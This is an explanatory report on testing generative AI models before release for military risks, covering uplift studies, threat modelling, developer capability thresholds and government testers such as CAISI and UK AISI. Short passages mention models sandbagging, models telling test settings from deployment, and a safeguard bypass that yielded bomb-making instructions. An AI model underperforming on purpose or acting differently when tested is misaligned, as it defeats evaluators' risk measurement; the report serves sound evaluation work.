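# Verifying the Military Risks of Generative AI Models Before Deployment

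## What a military risk is and what a test before release can show

Pre-deployment evaluation means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public or an organisation puts it into service. Part of this testing concerns military risk, which covers whether the model would help someone build a weapon, attack a computer network or fight a war, and whether the safeguards against such help hold up. Developers do much of the testing themselves, and government bodies and independent evaluators do some too, often on versions of the model that the public never sees.

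### Why one model bears on many weapons

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images, code or other material in response to a request. Developers create its abilities by training a network of simple processing units on very large collections of data, rather than by writing them by hand. When the network makes an error during training, the developers adjust the strengths of the connections between units, which are called the model's weights. Further training turns the network into an assistant that answers questions. Developers can also connect it to tools so that it works as an agent, running programs and working through tasks with many steps under little supervision.

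The models at issue here are general-purpose, unlike the computer in a guided missile, which is designed for one known job. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform many kinds of task because they have learned from large and varied data. A model trained on chemistry textbooks, network manuals and military history may have some ability in all three subjects, even if its developer only wanted a good office assistant. Useful and dangerous abilities also overlap. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that write working code also help create malware, and that systems that summarise scientific papers might help someone plan an attack. Such abilities are usually called dual-use because they can serve both civilian or defensive purposes and military or harmful ones.

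Testers have to search for a model's abilities because developers cannot determine them from its training plan alone. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early paper arguing for this kind of testing, warned that models sometimes have capabilities that researchers have not noticed.

### Misuse and reliance

Military risks can be divided by who is using the model. In misuse, an outsider such as a criminal group or a hostile state uses it to gain a means of attack. In reliance, an armed force uses the model for its own work, and the model's failures cause the harm. For example, it may pick out the wrong target or recommend force in a crisis that a human staff would have tried to calm. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, discuss proposals to use general-purpose models for decision support, intelligence, target acquisition and defence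 against drones. They argue that such models fail in ways that are hard to predict and unlike human error, and that connecting them to military systems gives an adversary new points of entry.

The same test score can reduce concern about misuse and increase concern about reliance. If a model fails nine out of ten exercises in planning an air strike, that is mildly reassuring to someone worried about who might download it, but disqualifying for a headquarters that wants to use it. Misuse testers need to find the best performance a determined person could get out of the model, while reliance testers need to know how badly it performs under ordinary difficulties, such as a tired operator and incomplete information.

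The list of domains from the US government's TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency testing group, is a convenient outline of the field. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, but does not limit the list to these. In the nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological domains, the main worry is that people without a weapon will misuse a model to get one. Critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, is more a target than a weapon, and overlaps heavily with cyberattack. Conventional military capabilities raise both kinds of risk, because the model that helps an enemy plan an attack may also be advising one's own commanders.

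None of these domains is testable as it stands. "The model could help terrorists" is too vague to test, but a test could confirm or contradict the claim that "with the model, amateurs get into a simulated office network within a day". A military-risk property is a testable fact about what a model can do, what it tends to do or how well its safeguards hold, where that bears on weapons, attacks or the conduct of war. To turn a vague worry into a testable property, evaluators write out a misuse pathway, the sequence of steps by which a given actor would use the model to cause a given harm. In its *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) for developers of general-purpose AI, the European Commission calls the mapping of such pathways risk modelling.

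### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability is what a model can do when a competent person tries to get it to perform a task. Evidence of capability depends on which version is tested and on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's best performance with tools, prompts, further training and repeated attempts. A model that refuses to discuss explosives may still be able to provide detailed information about them, so evaluators prefer to test a safeguards-reduced model, a version whose refusals and filters the developer has weakened or removed. The European Commission likewise counts the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards as part of the "model" that developers must assess. Test tasks range from answering written questions to attempting attacks on a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network.

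Even a very able model may add little to what people can already do. Uplift measures how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. To illustrate the method with a harmless task, suppose forty people who have never fixed a bicycle each try to replace a broken spoke and straighten the wheel. Twenty get a repair manual and a search engine, and the other twenty get the model as well. If nine people succeed without the model and twelve succeed with it, the uplift is three people in twenty, or 15 percentage points. The uplift could be this small even if the model answered every question perfectly, because the manual was decent and the hard part was physical skill. With groups this small, chance alone could easily produce the gap. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes uplift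 studies of this design for cyberattacks and for the planning of biological attacks.

Tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is what a model does when nobody is pushing it towards a particular answer. A model that can draft a plan for a first strike may never propose one, or it may propose one in every third simulated crisis. Song and colleagues treat tendency as the evidence that connects an ability to the likelihood of harm. Testers have to measure it as a frequency, over many runs in varied situations close to real use. They also have to test the version that people will use, since training and standing instructions can change how a model behaves. Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it would outside. This is getting harder to ensure, as Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment.

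Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and account controls that stop people from misusing a model's abilities. A classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those in a dangerous category. Testers assess safeguards by trying to get past them in the whole product as users receive it, filters included. This is a form of red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and look for harmful abilities or weak safeguards. A good result on safeguards is much less reassuring for an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues point out that users can remove the safeguards of such models more easily and that the developer cannot recall a model after release. The risk assessment then has to rely mostly on evidence of what the model can do.

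### What engineers mean by verification

In safety engineering, to verify a system is to show that it meets a stated requirement. Song and colleagues describe this as asking whether developers built the system right, and distinguish it from validation, which asks whether they built the right system. The requirement is often a number. Khlaaf and Myers West, who argue that AI developers have stripped such terms of much of their meaning, give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, which rate how dependably a protective system works when something goes wrong. A level 1 system may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of the occasions when it is needed, and a level 4 system on 0.001 to 0.01 per cent.

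A number like that also determines how much evidence is enough. If an emergency valve must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, engineers who relied on testing alone would need about 30,000 trials in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it meets the requirement. This is because a valve with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 would have a roughly 5 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 30,000) of passing them all. The trials would have to resemble the demands that the valve will meet in service. Engineers can also use what they know about how valves work and wear out, which reduces the number of trials they need.

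Model testers seldom have an agreed failure rate to test against. They cannot draw a fair sample of future requests, because anyone may ask anything and attackers will pick requests that the testers did not think of. Testers also know little about how the models work. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, and that computer scientists cannot yet give the robust, quantifiable assurances that mature safety-critical industries often require. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification under given assumptions, would give stronger assurance than any amount of testing. Song and colleagues judge that current methods cannot provide strong assurances of that kind about the behaviour of the most advanced models.

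The nearest substitute for a stated requirement is a capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or restrict release. Setting a threshold at least requires people to say beforehand what result would change their minds, but the threshold need not be numerical or public. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created the US government's label "covered frontier model" for a model above a classified threshold of cyber capability. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that the order contains no public definition of the term, so outsiders can't check whether a model meets it.

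### Finding an ability and ruling one out

If a model breaks into a test network, testers know it can break into that network, and a later failure would not change that. A failure is much harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have failed because the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early, or because a safeguard blocked it. The model may also have performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments.

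Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. Their best evidence is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) covering a common type of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at first exploited 5 per cent of the flaws. Another team then built better scaffolding, the program that gives a model tools and feeds the results back to it. With it, the same model exploited 71 per cent on a single attempt, about fourteen times the original figure, and all of them when it had several attempts. The model is old and testers have learned from cases like this one, but they still have no principled way to tell when they have measured a model's full ability.

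Tests of a model's tendencies and safeguards can also prove that a problem exists more easily than they can rule one out. One unprovoked escalation proves that a model sometimes escalates, and one successful bypass proves that a safeguard has a gap. But a model that shows no unprovoked escalation in a thousand runs may still escalate in rare cases, and a red team that finds no bypass may have lacked time or access. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions when asked in one unusual way, a flaw that was discovered only after release.

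A positive result proves only that a model can do the test task, and real tasks may differ. A simulated network that nobody defends is probably easier to enter than a bank's. Bengio and colleagues find that tests before release often seem to overstate a model's practical usefulness, because the tests leave out many of the complications of real work.

Negative results are still useful, at least for misuse. Barnett and Thiergart concede that misuse testers don't need to find the most a model can do. They need to get more out of it than an attacker could, and they can probably outdo an amateur if they have a version with reduced safeguards and are free to train it further. A state with its own specialists may match them, and their advantage largely disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations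 of 2024 were missing important avenues of attack. Careful testers therefore specify which attacker a negative result applies to, and report only that they did not get the model to do the task with the access, tools and number of attempts they had. Sometimes testing doesn't support even this limited finding. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and released them with additional safeguards as a precaution.

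### The order of the work

Evaluators first choose which properties and misuse pathways to test, and ideally set the capability thresholds before they see any results. They then need access to the unreleased model, preferably both the version meant for customers and one with reduced safeguards. Specialists test each domain using written questions, red-teaming, uplift studies, cyber ranges and, for military advice, simulated crises. Reviewers then examine how hard the testers tried, whether the model behaved differently because it was being tested, and whether another team would get the same results. The developer has testers attack the safeguards on the version it plans to release, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. Restrictions also affect people with good reasons to ask dangerous questions, such as vaccine researchers and network defenders. A developer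 can offer these users trusted access, which gives vetted people capabilities that the public does not get.

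## Deciding which capabilities and misuse pathways to test

Evaluators build a threat model to turn a fear such as "criminals could use this model to cut off a town's water" into a testable question. They name the attackers and their resources, write out the steps of the misuse pathway, and look for the step where most attempts fail today. Then they choose a way to measure how much the AI model helps with that step and set a capability threshold before running the test.

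### Building a threat model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives voluntary advice on this in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. The document is a second draft, and was still the latest version as of March 2026, according to an update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024). NIST advises developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile covers the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the model's relevance to each task, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles, because a criminal gang and a state would use automatic discovery of software flaws in different ways. Since the model doesn't exist yet, developers have to forecast its abilities from similar models already in use.

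The list of profiles also needs revising as models improve. For example, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extended the company's cyber safeguards to cover new ways of breaking widely used cryptography.

A misuse pathway can appear complete and still be one that nobody would follow. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that nightmare scenarios dominate policy on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because people confuse the possible with the plausible. NIST's procedure partly guards against this by having assessors estimate, for each profile, how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be. They consider how many attackers fit the profile, what they want, what tools they already have and what other obstacles they face, such as controls on materials.

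According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, OpenAI filters its list by whether a risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new and hard to reverse. Measurability differs from the other criteria because being hard to measure doesn't make a danger any smaller. It makes sense to require measurability when setting a threshold, but a risk that is hard to measure is still a concern.

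### A worked example

Suppose the attackers are four people with ordinary computing skills, no experience with industrial equipment, a few thousand dollars and three months. They want to cut off a town's water for a day. The numbers below are invented, and the example assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at another.

| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Choose a poorly defended water company | 0.9 |
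| Get into its office network | 0.9 |
| Cross from the office network to the system that runs the pumps | 0.1 |
| Stop the pumps | 0.8 |
| Keep staff from restarting them for a day | 0.5 |

The chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the five steps' chances, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 3.2 per cent. A model that raises the third step's chance from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the total to 9.7 per cent, while one that makes the first step certain raises it only to 3.6 per cent. Making a step certain divides the total by that step's present chance, which multiplies the total by ten for the third step, two for the fifth and about 1.1 for the first. A tester with a limited budget should therefore start with the third step, even if the model gives much more impressive answers about the first.

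The estimate assumes that the steps are independent, but a group that completes the third step is probably more skilled than most, and so more likely to complete the rest. If the chances of completing the last two steps were 0.95 and 0.8 among groups that reached them, the overall chance of success would be 6.2 per cent, nearly double the original estimate. Evaluators can allow for this by estimating the chance of completing each step only among groups that completed the earlier ones.

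Retries matter even more. If the group could attempt the third step ten times undetected, and each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, it would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. The last step would then be the hardest, and testers who had studied only the third would have missed it. This is one reason cyberattacks, where another attempt may be easy, need a different threat model from weapons that require scarce materials.

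Help with an easy step can still be dangerous if it leads more groups to attempt an attack. If a model made the first step so simple that ten times as many groups tried, the expected number of successful attacks would rise about tenfold, even though each group's chance of success had hardly changed. NIST therefore asks assessors to consider the number of malicious actors as well as their abilities.

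Nobody has reliable figures like these for real attacks. NIST suggests drawing on case studies, real data and expert opinion, but these sources will usually give only a rough range for each step. A rough range may still be enough to rank the steps, and the choice of what to test depends more on the ranking than on the total.

### Choosing a measurement and fixing the threshold

For the invented attack, testers could build a cyber range with an office network joined to a mock pump system. They could then run an uplift study in which people with the attackers' level of skill try to get from the office network to the pump system, some with the model and some without it. The developer might decide beforehand that a rise in the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent calls for stronger safeguards, because it would triple the whole attack's chance of success. By the usual statistical standard, testers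 would need about 60 attempts in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise. With ten in each group they would often miss it, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the model gives attackers little help.

NIST recommends starting with automated tests that take few resources and moving to more resource-intensive ones only if the results are unclear or worrying. This works if the first test is at least as easy as the real task, because a model that fails an easy version of a step probably can't do the hard version, provided the testers have drawn out its best performance.

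A study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights shows that defining a single threshold requires many decisions. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model gives non-experts uplift in planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. They first had to define a non-expert. For chemical weapons, they chose people who had passed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had not finished a degree in the field. For nuclear weapons, they required no courses and allowed at most two in nuclear science. They limited the scenarios to attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties and gave the comparison group a search engine.

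One group of participants planned an attack with the model from the start. Others planned without it, and some of these revised their plans with the model on a second day. This let the researchers separate the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts who didn't know which group a plan came from then estimated the chance of success for each step and for the plan as a whole, so the overall scores don't come from multiplying the step estimates as if the steps were independent. The scores are still expert opinions about written plans, and a plan that reads well may fail when the person who wrote it tries to carry it out.

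The result depended on the criterion. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed that it materially improved plans, compared with public tools, only in the radiological domain. A developer would have had to act on all four domains if its threshold was expert-level instruction, but only on the radiological domain if its threshold was material improvement. If the researchers had chosen the criterion after seeing the results, they could have reached either conclusion.

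### The developers' current thresholds

Anthropic's thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose current version, 3.4, took effect in July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Its levels include High and, above that, Critical. OpenAI may soon replace these thresholds, since Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

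The table gives the operative words for each kind of weapon. The Anthropic wording is from version 3.3 (May 2026), as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the two High thresholds, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the Critical one.

| Kind of weapon | Anthropic | OpenAI |
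|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons with potential for catastrophic harm | High: gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that lets them "create known biological or chemical threats" |
| Nuclear and radiological | No threshold in the 2026 policy | Not a tracked category |
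| Cyberattack | No threshold in the policy's change log | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: can develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, without human guidance |
| Conventional weapons | No threshold | Not a tracked category |

A zero-day exploit uses a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical cyber threshold.

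OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies the attacker (a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background), the harm and the baseline (the tools available in 2021), but not how often the attacker must succeed. As *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the wording could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Two honest evaluators with the same results could therefore disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

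NIST advises developers to measure marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to what existing tools, including existing models, already make possible. If five successive models each make attackers 20 per cent more successful than the one before, attackers become about 2.5 times as successful overall, but no single release looks like a large step. Comparing each model with the fixed 2021 baseline would show the whole rise. However, it would also attribute to the new model help that attackers could already get from an older one, so restricting the new model might achieve little. A developer could reasonably report both comparisons.

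Anthropic's CB-2 threshold fits the method of the worked example well because it identifies the step that now stops most attempts, which is finding one of the few world-leading specialists. The earlier wording, which *CB Threat Models* reproduces, covered models that could "significantly help" attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, and required potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording seems to require a more capable model, since a good assistant is not a substitute for a specialist, but it sets a lower bar for the harm. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification and believes that its old arguments for why models fell short still hold. ConductAtlas notes that the company made this judgement on its own, without re-running its earlier analyses. Scoring past models under both wordings would be a simple way to check it.

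A precisely worded threshold can still be hard to test, because only people with rare expertise can judge whether a model replaces that expertise. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* is an outside assessment of Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell below CB-2. It concludes that the key evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Three of them gave feedback on chemical weapons.

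A threshold should also determine what a developer does when a model reaches it. Anthropic commits to keep at least its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers, on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that a more demanding step, making a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely, is only a recommendation to the industry.

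Gupta and colleagues find that Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, like Anthropic and OpenAI, tie release to risk thresholds, but that their frameworks differ substantially in how they define and test those thresholds. The frameworks largely share a concern with non-experts, reliable help in producing and using a weapon, and expert-level instruction that makes a material difference.

Nuclear weapons have become less prominent in Anthropic's policy. In March 2025 the company added a chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic, 2026). The weapons thresholds in its 2026 policy cover only chemical and biological weapons.

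Neither company has a threshold for conventional weapons such as explosives, missiles and armed drones, or for help with targeting. However, The News International's *Anthropic tightens AI rules to prevent biological weapons development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's work against misuse after release also covers conventional weapons development. The lack of thresholds probably reflects a focus on catastrophes, because one person with a conventional weapon can rarely kill as many people as a successful biological attack could. That reasoning is weaker for a state or a large armed group, which could use small improvements in thousands of attacks.

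### Choosing which models to test

Testing every model this way would be too expensive, so developers and governments need a rule for choosing which ones to test. They can base the rule on the computing power used in training (compute), measured capability or intended use.

Compute is the easiest of these to check. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and governments can track the chips. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set its threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rule had an empirical basis, since general performance tends to improve predictably as developers increase compute and data together.

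*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that this rule treats a measure of scale as a measure of danger. Its best examples are military systems far below any such threshold. Ukrainian forces use modest hardware to run models with a few million parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Someone in China assembled Zhousidun, a dataset for training a model to find radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Chinese firms also trained strong general-purpose models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that met US export rules.

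Gupta and Reddie also argue that a compute limit is politically easy to bargain away when there is no agreed definition of the harm it should prevent. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework limiting exports of chips and model weights, but within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government approved exports of powerful H200-class chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie propose that regulators first define weaponisation, then test for it directly and adjust any compute limits to fit the results.

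The drone and ship-detection examples are evidence against using compute to measure danger, but much weaker evidence against using it to choose which general-purpose models to test. The developer of a ship detector already knows what it does, but a general-purpose model may have abilities its developer didn't plan, and larger models tend to have more of them. Using compute also avoids having to test a model to decide whether it needs testing, which a rule based on measured capability would require. Gupta and Reddie themselves accept that compute is measurable and enforceable, and say they don't consider it irrelevant. NIST similarly treats compute and model size as useful but imprecise rules of thumb.

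DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case for this defence because it is a general-purpose model. As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold catches fewer of the models it was meant to catch. If training efficiency doubled every year, after three years a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth as many, and the new model would escape testing. A model's abilities can also improve after training without any more training compute, as GPT-4 Turbo's did when testers gave it better scaffolding. A compute threshold therefore needs regular revision, and falling below it doesn't show that a model is safe.

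Measured capability is a more direct indicator of risk, and the US government relies on it to decide which models to label "covered frontier models". It is hard to find a test that takes few resources and misses few dangerous models. Gupta and Reddie criticise a well-known benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, for measuring what a model knows rather than what it can do. They also warn that developers may tune their models to whatever benchmark regulators adopt. False alarms are tolerable in a first screen because a fuller test can correct them, but nobody retests a model that the screen wrongly cleared.

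Attackers can ignore a developer's intentions, so intended use is a poor guide to misuse. Gupta and Reddie's definition of weaponisation therefore covers both "intentional employment" and "objective immediate capability" to cause or materially aid harm, because intent is hard to prove and evidence of it comes too late for prevention. They exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets. But intended use is the right starting point for testing the risks of relying on a model. An army that adopts a small targeting model should test it for targeting, even if it took little compute to train.

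The three rules work better together. Compute can determine which developers must run the cheap tests, and their results can determine which models need the expensive ones. Any model meant for military work would need testing for that work whatever its size or score.

### Why capability does not separate civilian from military models

Even a complete list of a model's abilities would not show whether it was a civilian or a military model, because the same ability can serve either purpose depending on who uses it and where. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives several examples. A model that helps doctors with diagnosis could help medics decide whom to treat first on a battlefield. One that answers customers' questions could analyse intelligence, and one that plans commercial deliveries could plan an army's supply deliveries.

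Hickey, who works at OpenAI, focuses on how states judge each other's intentions. If a government can't tell whether a rival's new model is for hospitals or for war planning, it may assume war planning and respond in kind. With older technologies, the cost and time of converting civilian equipment to military use gave rivals some warning. General-purpose models reduce that cost, so rivals get less warning as models become more general.

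Hickey looks for better evidence at four points in a model's life cycle: its training inputs, its capabilities, the applications built on it, and its deployment. Among the inputs, he thinks compute is the most promising for telling civilian from military work, though the same computers can run climate models or war simulations. His view is compatible with Gupta and Reddie's because they ask how dangerous a system is, while he asks what a state intends to do with it. At deployment, an armed force still has to connect the model to its equipment, test it in military conditions and make it work with existing systems. Contracts and company policies on who may use the model can also reveal its purpose.

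A few abilities are less ambiguous. For example, Gupta and Reddie would treat a system that can design new pathogens as a weaponised capability whatever its developer intended. But most abilities that matter in war resemble planning deliveries or summarising reports. Tests of these abilities can show that a model would be useful to an army, but almost any good office assistant would also pass them.

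## Who tests the models and how they get access before release

A developer can test its own model at any time, but anyone else needs the developer's cooperation or a law that compels access. Outside testing before release is voluntary in the United States and Britain. The European Union can demand access to a model, but it doesn't approve releases.

| Evaluator | Access before release | Power over the developer |
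|---|---|---|
| Developer's own teams | All versions, with or without safeguards | None of their own, since company leaders decide on release |
| Outside specialists | Whatever the developer agrees to | None beyond the contract |
| CAISI and its TRAINS Taskforce (US) | Unreleased models under voluntary agreements, often with safeguards reduced or removed | None under the agreements |
| National Security Agency (US) | Up to 30 days with models above a classified cyber threshold, if the developer volunteers them | Can label a model but cannot demand access to it |
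| AI Security Institute (UK) | Unreleased models, by agreement | None |
| AI Office (EU) | Notice of the largest models, and documents | Can demand documents and access to the model, backed by fines |

### Developers' teams and outside specialists

A developer's own staff can test early versions during training, switch off safeguards, retrain the model for a particular task and read the logs of every attempt. They can also keep testing for months. Outsiders can rarely do all of this, so the developer's staff have the best chance of finding a dangerous ability. But they work for a company that may lose money when a release is delayed, and their managers decide what to do with an unwelcome result.

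Developers use outside specialists for expertise they lack or for a second opinion. Amazon worked with Nemesys Insights on its uplift study of weapons planning, and MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell below the CB-2 threshold. Specialists see only what the developer agrees to show them, which could be a nearly finished model for a week or a full set of internal results. The developer also chooses the specialists and often pays them, so a firm that wants more work has a reason to avoid conflict with the developer. The firm's findings may still be right, but readers need to know which version it tested, for how long and with which safeguards, and whether the developer could edit its report.

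### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main contact for AI companies on testing. It is part of NIST, in the Department of Commerce, and began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to the Commerce Department, President Trump ordered the executive branch on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but the older name is still more familiar.

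CAISI gets its access through voluntary agreements. The first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from 2024 and gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and didn't include every leading developer. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. That brought the number of developers giving the government access before release to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

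NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total doesn't separate tests done before release from those done afterwards, and NIST didn't say which domains the tests covered or how often a result changed a developer's plans.

According to the announcement, developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, the agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other agencies may take part. The announcement doesn't mention a minimum testing period or any right to delay a release.

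Those other agencies work with CAISI through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The founding members listed by NIST include the Defense Department, with the National Security Agency; the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. The taskforce gives CAISI access to people who may legally work with secrets that a contractor or a developer's employee usually can't see, which matters most for the Energy Department's nuclear tests. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, CAISI's own job is to lead unclassified evaluations, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

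CAISI is small for this job and has had little stable leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives its budget as $10 million a year. In April 2026 the government hired a director and removed him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Two former officials cited in the story said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear this will let the White House alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

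### Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has about eight times CAISI's budget, according to ABC News, which would put it near $80 million a year. UK AISI also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. It can test open-weight models without such an agreement once the weights are public. It tested the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. Testers can run and alter an open-weight model as freely as an attacker can, but their results come too late to affect the release.

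The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that level. The Commission can demand documents and, if these aren't enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines were scheduled to begin in August 2026.

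These powers apply to developers that put models on the EU market, so they are better suited to checking a released model than to holding one back. The Act also excludes AI systems whose only purpose is military, defence or national security, so the AI Office has no authority over an army's own tools.

Several US states make developers document and report their own safety work. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar New York law that takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws gives a state laboratory the right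 to test an unreleased model. In Congress, the proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Japan set up an AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Its early publications included guides to evaluation and red-teaming, which help developers run their own tests but don't give the institute a right to access their models. Germany has also set up an AI Security Institute, according to the legal research group LawAI.

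The Chinese government has more direct control over what reaches the public. China has required filings for generative AI services since 2023, according to Collin Hogue-Spears, a manager at the software security company Black Duck, who is quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*. The James Madison Institute, an American think tank that opposes licensing, describes the result as a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what those products may say. The 2023 rules require a security assessment for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. A completed filing is therefore evidence that a company checked its chatbot's content, but poor evidence that anyone measured how much the chatbot could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

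Foreign institutes have done some of that measuring. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test that the two institutes ran before the weights were due. The test took place after the model was deployed for public use, but it gave defenders some warning before anyone could download a copy.

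### What access consists of

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* lists three forms the NSA's access could take: using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving access to test the security of classified networks.

Testing the model on the developer's own computers is the simplest option for the developer, but its staff may be able to see the evaluators' questions. That would be unacceptable if the questions revealed weapons secrets or a weakness in a military network. Running the model at a classified site keeps the questions secret, but the developer may then have to let the model's weights leave its own computers, and anyone who stole them would have a permanent copy of the model. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could make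 those systems a target. Confidentiality terms therefore have to protect both the developer's model and the government's tests.

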